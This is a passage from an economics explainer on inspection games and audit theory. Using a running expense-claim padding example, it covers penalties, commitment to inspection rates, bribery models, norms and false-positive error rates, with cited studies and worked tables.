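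A limit on checks can also begin to matter when the number of claims grows, even if the rules stay the same. An employer able to check 220 claims a month can check 22 per cent of 1,000 claims, which is more than it needs when the penalty is 50. If claims grow to 1,200, the same staff can check only about 18 per cent. If everybody gains the same amount from padding, everybody then starts padding, and the employer would need either 20 more checks a month or a penalty of at least 55 to bring the violation rate back to 5 per cent.

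Pradiptyo's criticism of Tsebelis depends on whether inspection is fixed or adjustable. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2006) rebuilt Tsebelis's game using findings from studies conducted mainly in the United Kingdom. It concluded that harsher punishment may reduce offending, but that rewarding people who obey the law does so more reliably. The conclusion about rewards holds only while the authority leaves enforcement and punishment unchanged. That assumption is plausible for an overstretched police force that will use all its officers in any case, but the criticism does not answer Tsebelis's argument where the police can reduce enforcement in response to better behaviour.

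### Violations that need two offenders

Tsebelis defended his analysis against two critics in Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), an exchange subtitled *Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* Peter Ordeshook argued that a proper model could not rely on two-player games, and accused Tsebelis of some technical errors. William Bianco wanted a repeated game. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games*, judged that Tsebelis's critique of decision theory had survived the commentaries. Franckx nevertheless lists Weissing and Ostrom among the critics of Tsebelis's claim about penalties.

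A later model of bribery supports Ordeshook's concern about the number of players. *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012) models a briber, an official and an inspector. The briber decides whether to pay, and the official, who always takes the money, decides whether to do the favour in return. The inspector decides whether to check, and prefers catching a completed exchange to catching a bribe that led to no favour.

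In a numerical example, the bribe is 10 and the favour is worth 40 to the briber, who loses a further 50 if an inspector catches him. The official gains 10 from returning the favour, perhaps because it keeps a useful relationship going, and loses 50 if he is caught doing so. The inspector gains 38 from a check that uncovers a completed exchange and 8 from one that uncovers a bribe without a favour, and loses 2 if there was no bribe.

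| | Both penalties 50 | Briber's penalty 100 | Official's penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Cases with a bribe | 8% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| Share of bribes followed by a favour | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Cases with a completed exchange | 4% | 4.6% | 3.5% |

Doubling the briber's penalty leads to fewer bribes but more completed exchanges. The inspection rate has to stay at 20 per cent, where the official is indifferent between returning the favour and keeping the money without doing anything in return. At that rate, a briber who faces a larger penalty will keep bribing only if the official returns the favour more often. Catching a bribe is then worth more to the inspector on average, so the inspector breaks even at a lower rate of bribery. Completed exchanges still increase because the rate of bribery falls by less than the official's reliability rises.

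A larger penalty for the official has the opposite effect. The inspection rate must fall to 10 per cent to keep him indifferent. The lower risk would make bribery more attractive, so the official must become less reliable to keep the briber indifferent. Bribes become more common because the inspector gains less from the average catch, but fewer of them lead to a favour.

Spengler concludes that the law should punish the official's favour as heavily as possible and the briber as lightly as possible. He adapted a 2007 model by Johann Graf Lambsdorff and Mathias Nell, who took the probability of detection as fixed and recommended severe penalties for both bribing and returning the favour. German criminal law sets the same maximum punishment for giving and taking bribes.

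Spengler's advice depends on all three parties being indifferent in equilibrium. If the official's penalty is so small that he always returns the favour, the model reduces to Tsebelis's game, and a larger penalty for the briber lowers only the inspection rate. Spengler also assumes that inspections never fail and that the offenders cannot bribe the inspector. Even so, the model shows that "the penalty" is too vague a term when a violation needs two people, such as an employee who pads a claim and a manager who knowingly signs it.

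### Repeated inspection

Repeated encounters between police and offenders, which Bianco raised as an objection, need not change the result by themselves. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, a permanent regulator faces a new firm in each period, and all that firms know about the past is when convictions occurred. If the regulator can start and stop inspecting without extra cost, each period repeats the one-off game.

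The outcome changes if starting and stopping inspections is costly, for example because staff need time to learn about an industry. After a conviction, everyone knows that the regulator was inspecting. If it were sure to continue, no firm would offend and inspecting would be wasteful, so it must sometimes stop. But it will pay the cost of stopping only if continuing would bring no convictions for a while. In equilibrium, each conviction is therefore followed by a spell in which no firm offends, even though the regulator may already have stopped inspecting. For a patient regulator, the length of this spell in periods is roughly the cost of starting and stopping once, divided by the cost of inspecting for one period.

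Suppose the employer's auditor handles one claim per period, and moving him onto expenses or back to other work costs 10 each way. An inspection that finds nothing costs 2. If the employer is patient, employees stop padding for about 10 periods after each catch, then pad 10 per cent of claims until the next catch. This rate is higher than the usual 5 per cent because the employer needs a better chance of a catch to justify moving the auditor.

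| | F = 50 | F = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | 20% | 10% |
| Quiet periods after a catch | 10 | 10 |
| Average further periods until the next catch | 50 | 100 |
| Long-run violation rate | 8.3% | 9.1% |

A permanent increase in the penalty therefore raises violations in the long run. It halves the inspection rate, so employees are caught less often and there are fewer of the periods without violations that follow a catch. In the short run, it lowers violations. If the penalty doubles unexpectedly while employees are padding, they stop for about 10 periods. An increase from 50 to 52 would be too small to make them stop.

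Violations are less frequent in the long run when starting an inspection costs less. With a penalty of 50, the long-run violation rate would fall from 8.3 to about 7.1 per cent if moving the auditor onto expenses cost 5 instead of 10.

Dilmé and Garrett warn that their result about penalties depends on the details of the model. They expect that raising penalties in all industries would increase deterrence if the regulator always had to inspect some industry and could only choose which one, because total inspection would not fall. Penalties work for the same reason when inspection capacity is limited.

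Some evidence supports the existence of quiet spells. Dilmé and Garrett cite studies in which bread manufacturers lowered their mark-ups after price-fixing prosecutions in their region, and a fine on one paper mill reduced water-pollution violations by other firms in the same state the following year. These studies suggest that enforcement deters others for a time, but they do not test whether larger penalties lead to more offending in the long run.

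### Copying others and following norms

An equilibrium is a poor guide to behaviour if people never reach it. In the evolutionary models by Kolokoltsov and colleagues and by Ishikawa and Fontanari, people copy others who are doing better instead of working out their best response.

In the basic version of the model by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, inspection and violation rates settle down instead of cycling indefinitely. The model assumes that the inspector sees the current violation rate and immediately chooses the best inspection rate for it, and that each additional inspection costs more than the last. If violations rise above the equilibrium rate, the inspector immediately increases inspections by a moderate amount, and violating is no longer worthwhile.

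If the inspector plans ahead, the equilibrium rates of inspection and violation stay the same, but the equilibrium is more fragile because a small departure from the path that leads to it can grow. If each further inspection costs less than the last, the inspector hardly checks when violations are rare and checks intensively when they are common, and both rates go through widening cycles.

Kolokoltsov and colleagues also consider social norms, assuming that people feel uncomfortable breaking a rule that nearly everybody follows and that this discomfort fades quickly once violations become common. The penalty can then have a large effect, but how large depends on what happened before.

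The version of the expenses example with rising inspection costs shows this most clearly. Suppose padding a claim causes an employee discomfort worth 5 when fewer than 4.5 per cent of claims are padded, and no discomfort otherwise. The table shows what happens when an employer starts with a strong norm against padding and a penalty of 50, gradually lowers the penalty, and then tries to reduce padding again.

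| Penalty | Violation rate | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.75% | intact |
| 32 | about 4.5% | barely intact |
| 30 | 6.7% | lost |
| 50 | 5% | lost |
| 63 | 3.5% | restored |

Cutting the penalty from 50 to 32 seems almost harmless. The next small cut destroys the norm, and returning to 50 does not restore it, because 5 per cent of claims are still padded and nobody feels uncomfortable about padding their own. The employer has to raise the penalty above 62.5 to reduce violations enough for the norm to recover. Two employers with the same staff, penalty and inspection costs can therefore have different violation rates because one was once too lenient.

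## Choosing the inspection rate and the penalty in advance

So far, the inspector has checked claims only when a check was worthwhile at the time, which required some violations to remain. If the principal can fix the inspection rate in advance and employees believe the announcement, inspections continue at that rate even when there are no violations to find. The principal can then deter everybody, and a larger penalty makes this possible with fewer inspections.

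### What commitment is worth

Suppose the owners of a large firm lose 100 from every padded claim, whether or not the auditor finds it, perhaps because false accounts cause trouble with the tax office. The owners also pay for inspections, at 1 per check plus another 1 if the claim was correct. The table compares their average costs per claim when the auditor decides case by case and when the owners announce an inspection rate and keep to it. It leaves out the catch reward, assuming this is the auditor's reputation for finding padded claims.

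| | No commitment, F = 50 | No commitment, F = 100 | Commitment, F = 50 | Commitment, F = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Inspection rate | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Harm from violations | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of checks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Extra cost of needless checks | 0.19 | 0.095 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total per claim | about 5.4 | about 5.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

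With a penalty of 50, commitment cuts the cost from about 5.4 to 0.4, even though the auditor checks the same share of claims. Doubling the penalty saves about 0.2 per claim with or without commitment. This saving is half the total cost for owners who can commit, but less than 4 per cent for owners who cannot, because most of their cost is harm that the penalty does not affect.

At an inspection rate of exactly 20 per cent, employees are indifferent, so the owners would be relying on them to comply anyway. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume instead that indifferent people do whatever is worst for the principal. In one of their examples, half the applicants for a benefit are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. The penalty for wrongly claiming the larger payment is 4, so the critical audit rate is 1/4. At this rate, the principal's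 worst-case payoff is 0.25. Just above it, everybody tells the truth and the payoff is close to 1.875. No rate is best, because the principal can always gain a little by lowering the rate towards 1/4 without reaching it.

The owners should choose a rate comfortably above the critical one. Announcing 25 per cent instead of 20 raises their cost from 0.4 to 0.5 per claim, whereas announcing 19 per cent leads everybody to pad and costs the owners about 100. A margin also protects them if they have underestimated the gain from padding. If the gain is 12 instead of 10, for example, they need to check 24 per cent of claims.

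Das and colleagues prove that a principal who can commit never loses from a larger penalty. If the penalty doubles, the principal can halve the audit rate. Everybody then behaves as before and pays the same penalties on average, while the principal spends less on audits. In their simulations, audit rates fell as penalties rose. Raising the cost of an audit from 0.6 to 0.9 made the policy more expensive but left the audit rates unchanged. Without commitment, a higher inspection cost leads to more violations.

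However, full deterrence is not always worth its cost. In another of their simulations, most people were entitled to the highest payment, and the principal did best by letting the rest claim it too. Similarly, if only 3 employees in 1,000 would pad a claim, tolerating them costs the owners 0.3 per claim, while deterring them costs 0.4 with a penalty of 50. In this case, a larger penalty does reduce violations, because doubling it lowers the cost of deterrence to 0.2 and makes inspection worthwhile for the owners.

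Commitment also helps an inspector with a limited number of visits, but only while he has some left. In the model that von Stengel takes from Dresher, the inspected party can see when the inspector comes. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use in two periods, and the inspected party loses as much if caught as it gains from an unnoticed violation. The inspector uses the visit in the first period with probability one third. If he commits to this plan, the inspected party complies in the first period and violates in the second only if the visit has already been used, so there is a violation one third of the time. With zero-sum payoffs and no commitment, the inspected party also violates in the first period one third of the time, which raises the overall chance of a violation to five ninths.

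### Why the promise is hard to keep

If announcing the inspection rate deters all padding, every claim the auditor checks is correct, and each check loses 2. Employees decide whether to pad this month's claims before the auditor looks at them, so the auditor can then skip the checks and save money without changing any claim. If employees foresee this, padding returns to 5 per cent.

An auditor who does not bear the harm from violations has even less reason to keep the promise. If he decides case by case, his gains from catching violations just cover his inspection costs, but if he keeps to inspecting 20 per cent of claims and nobody pads them, he loses 0.4 per claim. Von Stengel's inspector gains from commitment because undetected violations hurt him, but in a large firm most of that gain goes to the owners.

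Economists faced the same difficulty with contracts in which one party knows something the other can learn only through a costly check. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) gives the classic model. In its best-known form, a borrower repays a fixed amount if the business has done well enough, and the lender checks the accounts whenever the borrower reports earning too little to pay. This arrangement resembles an ordinary loan with bankruptcy. Because the lender is certain to check such a report, the borrower gains nothing by lying, and each check confirms what the borrower reported.

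Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, considered a principal who wants to collect money from people whose wealth he does not know. The principal could be a tax authority, a manager, or the bandits demanding tribute from a village in Kurosawa's film. He announces how much each person must pay based on reported wealth, how likely each report is to be audited, and how much he will take after an audit. The best schemes usually audit at random, audit low reports more often than high ones, and give money back to people whom an audit shows to be honest.

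Suppose a taxpayer has either 30 or 100, and the authority wants to collect 20 from a poor taxpayer and 40 from a rich one. It can take everything from anyone it catches lying. If it charges 20 for a report of 30, it must audit a quarter of those reports. A rich taxpayer who lies then keeps 80 three quarters of the time and nothing otherwise. That averages 60, the same as he keeps by telling the truth. The authority could instead charge 25 for a report of 30 and refund all of it if an audit confirms the report. It then needs to audit only 20 per cent of those reports. Poor taxpayers still pay 20 on average, but a rich taxpayer who lies faces the higher charge and never gets the refund.

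The refund reduces the number of audits needed, but makes the promise to audit even harder to keep. Border and Sobel point out that a principal whose scheme works already knows what an audit will find. Carrying it out means paying for both the audit and the taxpayer's refund. Their model assumes that he will do so anyway. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png's *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) makes the same assumption. It extends the analysis to taxpayers who dislike risk and also favours random audits.

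Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde dropped this assumption in *The Tax Compliance Game* (1986). In their model, the tax authority audits only when it expects to recover at least the cost of the audit. Some taxpayers always report honestly, and the others cheat if it pays. In the expenses example, if 80 in 100 employees would never pad a claim, the other 20 pad a quarter of their claims, and the overall violation rate is 5 per cent. If only 60 would never pad, the other 40 pad an eighth of theirs, and the rate is still 5 per cent. When more employees are honest, the others therefore pad more often. An employer who can commit to an inspection rate in advance deters everyone who might pad for 0.4 per claim, however many employees are honest.

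A principal who cannot commit may also change the contract. In *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997), an agent has either high or low production costs and may lie about which. The contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. The principal orders more from a high-cost agent than he would if he knew the agent's costs. He also audits more often than he would with commitment, whereas in the expenses example the inspection rate is 20 per cent either way. A likely reason is that a larger order increases what an agent can gain by exaggerating his costs, so more frequent audits are needed to offset the temptation.

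### Making the promise believable

An employer who deals with the same employees every month has some reason to keep the promise. Skipping the checks saves 0.4 per claim this month, but if the employees find out and go back to padding 5 per cent of claims, the employer loses about 5 per claim every month after that. This reason holds only if employees can tell when checks are skipped. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, firms see only convictions, and a policy that deters every offence produces none. The employer therefore has to make the checks visible, for example by publishing how many claims the auditor examined, including those where he found nothing wrong.

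Hiring the auditor in advance also helps. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, study an authority that cannot add or remove staff at short notice. They argue that it will use all its capacity if it gains anything from a successful case. Once the employer has paid the auditor's salary, the only drawback of a check may be that honest employees resent it. The break-even violation rate then falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If checks caused no resentment, the auditor would lose nothing by checking correct claims, and the employer could keep the promise without special effort.

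Another approach is to give the decision to somebody with different incentives. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, analysed a government that can commit to the totals in its audit policy but not the details, because the public cannot verify how it divides its audits among taxpayers. The government usually does worse than it would with full commitment if it controls the details itself, but it can do just as well as with full commitment if it delegates them to a manager whose pay depends only on the totals. The owners of a firm could similarly reward an audit manager for completing 200 checks per 1,000 claims, so that he carries out checks they would be tempted to skip. This works only if the owners cannot secretly change his contract once all claims are correct.

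In *Mediated audits*, Pollrich (2017) instead withholds some information from the principal. The agent reports to a mediator, who picks a contract at random, with probabilities that depend on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so he cannot be sure what an audit would find. The mediator can leave him just enough doubt to make auditing worthwhile.

Delegation is harder when many auditors each handle a few cases. *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing* (Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet, 2012) describes the policy that raises the most revenue from firms of unknown income. The tax authority never audits firms that report at or above some threshold, and it audits the others often enough that no firm wants to cheat by reporting less than the threshold. Cheating firms then report exactly the threshold, so audits uncover no evasion. Auditors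 paid according to the evasion they uncover will want to audit firms at or above the threshold, and auditors whose pay does not depend on results will not make the effort. A bonus based on total revenue will not motivate them either, because each auditor has too little effect on it.

Di Porto and colleagues estimated the cost of this problem from the records of INPS, the Italian agency that audits firms' labour taxes. They fitted a model in which auditors try to catch as many cheaters as possible, then simulated the threshold policy. Simulated revenue rose by only about 5 per cent, partly because the agency was already collecting more than 80 per cent of the theoretical maximum. INPS did not audit a random sample of firms, so the estimate relies on the model to infer how much firms evade. The estimate also measures lost taxes, whereas the expenses example assumes that the harm from a violation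 is ten times the violator's gain. If the harm were only 10, commitment would reduce the owners' cost from about 0.9 to 0.4 per claim. Commitment therefore matters most when the harm from violations far exceeds the violators' gain.

### An inspector who prefers violations

Commitment deters violations only if whoever sets the rate wants to deter them. In *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, Andreozzi (2004) found that when the inspector moves first, giving the inspector stronger incentives to enforce the law increases the frequency of violations. Without commitment, a larger reward for catching violations lowers their frequency.

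The expenses example can produce such a reversal. Suppose the auditor sets and announces the rate, and every padded claim costs him 10 in complaints from the owners, whether he catches it or not. With a penalty of 50, he has two sensible options, which are to check just over or just under 20 per cent of claims. If he checks just over 20 per cent, nobody pads and he loses about 0.4 per claim. If he checks just under 20 per cent, everybody pads and each check brings him 38. That earns him about 7.6 per claim, but the complaints cost him 10, so he loses about 2.4 per claim and prefers the higher rate, which deters padding.

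If the owners raise his catch reward from 39 to 79, each successful check brings him 78. Checking just under 20 per cent of claims now earns him about 15.6 per claim, or 5.6 after the complaints. He therefore announces a rate slightly too low to deter anybody, and every employee pads. In general, he prefers to deter violations only if each one costs him at least

(g / F) × (b + w).

This threshold is 8 with a reward of 39 and 16 with a reward of 79. Doubling the penalty brings it back down to 8, which is less than the 10 the auditor loses from complaints, so he goes back to deterring everybody. The larger penalty works because he can check only half as many claims before employees stop padding, so he gains less by letting them pad.

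### How large the penalty should be

If the employer commits to an inspection rate in advance, full deterrence in the expenses example costs 2 × g / F, or 20/F, per claim. That is 0.4 with a penalty of 50, 0.2 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,000. With a penalty of 10,000, the employer would need to check only 1 claim in 1,000. The cost keeps falling as the penalty rises, which is Becker's case for the largest possible penalty. Real employers do not set ruinous penalties for small false claims, and economists have offered several reasons why they should not.

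One limit on penalties is that people cannot lose more than they have. Border and Sobel cap the penalty at the agent's wealth, and note that courts would stop a manager from torturing his subordinates. If an employee has only 60 to lose, a nominal penalty of 100 is really 60. An inspection rate of 10 per cent then leaves him with an average gain of 4 from padding, and the employer has to check about 17 per cent of claims to deter him. If the employer cannot tell who has little to lose, it must check everybody at the higher rate.

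The law also restricts penalties. Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, note that most American states limit the daily fine a regulator can impose on a firm for a violation. They add that large fines do great harm when a court convicts the innocent. Other laws tie the penalty to the size of the violation. Das and colleagues mention China's fines of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export, and Virginia's rule that toll evaders pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100.

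Employees who dislike risk find rare, large penalties more frightening, so the employer needs even fewer checks. Suppose an employee has savings of 200 and values wealth by its square root, a common way to represent mild dislike of risk. With a penalty of 50, an inspection rate of about 19 per cent deters him. With a penalty of 100, less than half that rate is enough, about 8.7 per cent. But a large penalty imposes a heavy risk on anyone who violates the rule anyway. If the penalty is a fine, the authority gains the money, but nobody gains from the offender's anxiety. A principal who cares about the people being inspected may therefore prefer a smaller penalty and more checks.

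Offenders can also spend money and effort on avoiding detection. Arun Malik argued in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) that the largest possible fine may be a mistake because it can encourage this wasteful effort. How much this matters depends on how the avoidance works. For example, forged receipts that fool half of all checks save an employee an average of 5 in penalties, whether the employer checks 20 per cent of claims with a penalty of 50 or 10 per cent with a penalty of 100. In this case, the larger penalty gives employees no extra reason to forge receipts.

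If a tip-off about the auditor's plans instead lowers the chance of a check by a fixed 5 percentage points, it saves an employee 2.5 on average when the penalty is 50 and 5 when it is 100. The table shows the inspection rate needed to deter padding if the tip-off costs the employee 1.

| Penalty | Rate needed without tip-offs | Rate needed with tip-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 23% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% |
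| 1,000 | 1% | 5.9% |

However large the penalty, the employer must check more than 5 per cent of claims, because at a lower rate an employee with a tip-off would face no checks. Penalties much above 100 therefore save far less than the simple formula suggests. Collusion with the auditor is a more serious obstacle. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, found that when collusion is easy enough, auditing is not worthwhile for a principal who cannot commit to auditing in advance, even if the sanctions on fraud are very stiff.

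### Different penalties for different violations

If every offence carries the largest penalty, someone who has decided to break the rules has no reason to choose a minor offence over a serious one. George Stigler's 1970 work on law enforcement made this the standard argument for graded penalties, and economists call it marginal deterrence. Bond and Hagerty give the usual example, that the law should make a potential offender prefer no crime to armed robbery, and armed robbery to murder.

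Suppose an employee can pad a dinner claim for a gain of 10 or invent a trip for a gain of 25. The largest possible penalty is 100, and the employer checks 20 per cent of claims. If both offences carry a penalty of 100, padding a dinner claim brings −10 on average and inventing a trip brings 5, so the employee invents a trip. If the employer cuts the penalty for padding to 20, padding brings 6 on average, so the employee pads a dinner claim instead.

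Bond and Hagerty discuss two objections to this solution. First, the authority can often vary its inspections instead of its penalties. If the employer can see which claims include a trip, it can check 25 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. A penalty of 100 for either offence then deters both. Second, a lighter penalty for minor offences tempts people who would otherwise have obeyed. An employee who would gain only 15 from inventing a trip complies when both penalties are 100, but starts padding dinners when the penalty for padding falls to 20.

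Bond and Hagerty use their model to explain when graded penalties are worth using despite this drawback. An authority cannot keep a promise to investigate every suspicious case if there are too many. Suppose the employer has staff for 150 checks per 1,000 claims, and padded claims look suspicious, so the auditor checks those first. With a penalty of 50, an employee who pads when nobody else does is certain to be checked and loses 40. If everybody pads, the chance of a check is only 15 per cent and each employee gains 2.5 on average. No padding and universal padding can therefore each persist under the same rules, and Bond and Hagerty call the second a crime wave.

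In the model, some reduction in the penalty for moderate offences always does more good than harm during a crime wave. Offenders who would have committed severe crimes switch to moderate ones, and there are no law-abiding people who might start offending because the penalty is lighter. When crime is low, the harm from law-abiding people turning to moderate offences often outweighs the benefit of fewer severe crimes, and the largest penalty for both offences is then best. An authority that does not know whether crime will be high or low has to weigh the benefit of a lighter penalty in one case against the harm in the other.

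### Choosing inspections and penalties together

Punishing people, or merely threatening to, also does harm. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) consider a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. The hospital announces how likely it is to audit each record and how severely it will punish a violation. The employee then picks the record most worth looking at. Threatening a more severe punishment harms the hospital more, even if it never imposes it, because fear worsens the working atmosphere and lowers productivity.

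The expenses example shows how such a cost sets a limit. Suppose each unit of penalty costs the employer 0.002 per claim in lost goodwill, and the employer always checks just enough claims to deter padding. The total cost per claim is

20 / F + 0.002 × F.

| Penalty | Inspection rate | Cost of inspections | Cost of fear | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
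| 200 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The best penalty is 100, where the two costs are equal. It rises with the square root of the cost of a needless check. If a needless check cost 8 instead of 2, the best penalty would be 200 and the employer would check 5 per cent of claims. If fear of the penalty were four times as costly, the best penalty would be 50 and the employer would check 20 per cent. The employer should use larger penalties where inspections are expensive and smaller ones where fear of the penalty does more harm.

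With only one kind of violation, the total cost falls until the penalty reaches its best level and then rises. An employer could find that level by raising the penalty in small steps until costs stopped falling. This method can fail in the hospital's problem because, as Blocki and colleagues show, the results may improve, worsen and improve again as the penalty increases. Finding the best audit probabilities for a given penalty is a standard calculation, but choosing both together is harder because the deterrent effect depends on their product. The main result of Blocki and colleagues is a method that comes as close as desired to the best combination in a reasonable amount of computing time.

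*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to several inspectors who can each audit only certain cases, such as managers who check only their own staff, and allows a different punishment for each target. This version can separate the standing cost of a severe policy from the cost of carrying out a punishment, such as replacing a dismissed hospital employee. The distinction matters for a principal who can commit, because if deterrence succeeds completely and checks make no mistakes, the principal never punishes anybody and bears only the standing cost.

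### Using the inspection record when the penalty is fixed

If a regulator cannot raise the penalty or hire more inspectors, it can still make future inspections depend on past behaviour. Solan and Zhao study an inspector who can visit only one of two firms in each period. In one example, a firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 0.7 from a detected one, so the penalty F, the difference between the two outcomes, is 1.7. Deterring a firm that thinks only about the present requires an inspection rate of about 59 per cent. The inspector cannot visit both firms that often, so with fixed rates he can deter only one.

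Firms that care about the future are easier to deter. In Solan and Zhao's scheme, a firm that passes an inspection is inspected less often later, and eventually gets some periods with no inspections, in which it can violate freely. A firm that fails an inspection is inspected in every later period. The inspector puts off the free periods as long as possible, because the prospect of them makes firms comply in the meantime.

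The gain is large if the firms are patient. If they value a payoff in the next period at 90 per cent of the same payoff now, and later violations are discounted at the same rate, fixed inspection rates lead to a total of 10 violations. Joseph Greenberg's 1984 scheme, which sorts firms into three groups according to their record, reduces the total to about 7.5. Solan and Zhao's scheme reduces it to 0.36. But it requires the inspector to make promises even harder to keep than a fixed rate. He must leave a firm alone when he knows it will violate, and if he catches one firm, he must inspect it for ever and leave the other uninspected.

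## False positives when violations are rare

In most of the examples so far, inspectors have reached the right verdict on every claim they checked. Real inspectors make mistakes, for example when an honest employee has lost a receipt or a restaurant has printed the wrong date on one. Suppose the employer recognises 90 per cent of the padded claims it checks (t = 0.9) and wrongly judges 5 per cent of the correct ones to be padded (f = 0.05). Even at these error rates, about half of the accusations are wrong if 5 per cent of claims contain padding.

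### How many accusations are right

Suppose the employer checks 1,000 claims. Fifty contain padding, and it detects 45 of them. The other 950 are correct, and it wrongly accuses the employee in 5 per cent of these, or 47.5. Only 45 of the 92.5 accusations are right. In general, the share of right accusations is

q × t / (q × t + (1 − q) × f).

| Violation rate | Right accusations per 1,000 checks | Wrong accusations per 1,000 checks | Share of accusations that are right |
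|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |

The auditor makes errors at the same rates in every row. As violations become rarer, the auditor has fewer padded claims to find, but the number of honest employees who could be falsely accused hardly changes. The last row uses the violation rate that official figures imply for British members of parliament. With these error rates, fewer than 2 in 100 accusations against them would be correct.

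When violations are rare, reducing false positives raises the share of accusations that are correct far more than catching the last few violators does. If 5 per cent of claims are padded, catching every padded claim would raise that share only from 49 to 51 per cent, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent.

Errors also distort estimates of how common violations are. If 1 per cent of claims contain padding, checking a random sample leads to accusations in 5.85 per cent of cases, nearly six times the true rate. The employer can correct the estimate by subtracting f from the accusation rate and dividing by t − f, but this requires an accurate value of f. An employer who believed that f was 4 per cent instead of 5 would estimate the violation rate at about 2.2 per cent, more than twice the true figure.

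### What false positives cost the inspector

A false accusation can lead to an appeal, an apology or a lasting grudge. If each false accusation costs the employer e, checking a correct claim costs an extra f × e on average. With e = 20, this is 0.05 × 20 = 1, the value of w in the standard example. So if honest employees don't mind a check that clears them, w can stand for the average cost of false accusations per correct claim checked.

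With t = 0.9, the break-even violation rate is therefore about 5.5 per cent, as before. In general, it is

q = (c + f × e) / (t × b + f × e).

If a false accusation cost the employer 100 instead of 20, the violation rate would be about 15 per cent. If the cost stayed at 20 and the false-positive rate were 1 per cent, the violation rate would be 3.4 per cent. More accurate checks therefore reduce violations even when the employer decides case by case.

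A larger penalty may instead increase padding, because an employee facing dismissal will fight a false accusation harder than one facing a warning. If doubling the penalty also doubles the employer's cost of a false accusation, from 20 to 40, the break-even rate rises from 5.5 to 8.1 per cent, and padding increases.

The share of accusations that are correct is a poor measure of how well inspection works. At the equilibrium violation rate of 5.5 per cent, about 51 per cent of accusations are correct. If false accusations cost the employer 100, about 76 per cent would be correct, but only because nearly three times as many employees would pad their claims.

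### How errors weaken deterrence

Suppose a wrongly accused employee loses as much as a guilty one. He has to repay 10 that he really spent and pay a fine of 40. An honest employee then loses a × f × F on average, while one who pads a claim gains g and loses a × t × F. Honesty is the better choice when

a × (t − f) × F is at least g.

With a penalty of 50, the employer must check 10 / (0.85 × 50), or about 23.5 per cent of claims, instead of 20 per cent. Missed violations alone would raise the rate to 22.2 per cent, and false positives account for the rest of the increase. With a penalty of 100, the rate is 11.8 per cent.

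Deterrence depends only on the difference between t and f, so one percentage point more false positives weakens deterrence as much as one percentage point more missed violations. This result comes from Ivan Png's *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986). It applies to error rates, and the number of people affected can still differ widely. When 5 per cent of claims contain padding, an extra percentage point of false positives adds 9.5 false accusations per 1,000 checks, while an extra percentage point of missed violations adds only 0.5 missed violations.

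Png's result also assumes that people care only about average gains and losses. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, argued that false positives do more damage when people dislike risk, because an honest person who is wrongly fined ends up poorer than a thief who pays the same fine but keeps the stolen money. They tested this with 192 students in Milan, each of whom could steal 10 euros from another and risked a 10-euro fine. In the first study, 29.2 per cent stole when the verdicts were always right. This rose to 81.3 per cent when thieves escaped the fine half the time, and to 86.5 per cent when honest students were fined half the time.

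The second study used new participants, who each made only one choice. The gap was wider, with 75.0 per cent stealing when thieves could escape and 91.7 per cent when honest students could be fined. Rizzolli and Stanca then changed how much money the students started with, so that a fine hurt the first group more and the second group less. The pattern reversed, with 94.4 per cent stealing in the first group and 77.8 per cent in the second. This supports their explanation that the damage depends on how much a fine hurts, not on a special dislike of injustice.

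The experiment is weaker evidence about small error rates. With perfect verdicts, a thief only broke even, and the errors made theft profitable by 5 euros on average, so the large increase in theft is unsurprising.

Rizzolli and Tremewan, in *Hard labor in the lab* (2018), compared two procedures that should in theory deter stealing equally well. The *severe* procedure punished 90 per cent of those who stole and 50 per cent of those who did not. The *lenient* one punished 50 per cent and 10 per cent. In both, stealing raised the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points.

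The 146 participants in Vienna first did a tedious computer task, moving 96 sliders to the middle of their lines. They then stated how much they would pay to avoid doing it again. Next, they decided how much to steal from another participant, up to 5 euros, first without the threat of punishment and then under each procedure. For 76 of them, the punishment was to repeat the task. The other 70 faced a fine equal to the amount they had stated.

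| | No punishment | Lenient procedure | Severe procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who stole, fine | 65.7% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Share who stole, repeated task | 75.0% | 63.2% | 48.7% |
| Average theft by those who stole, fine | €4.07 | €4.61 | €4.46 |
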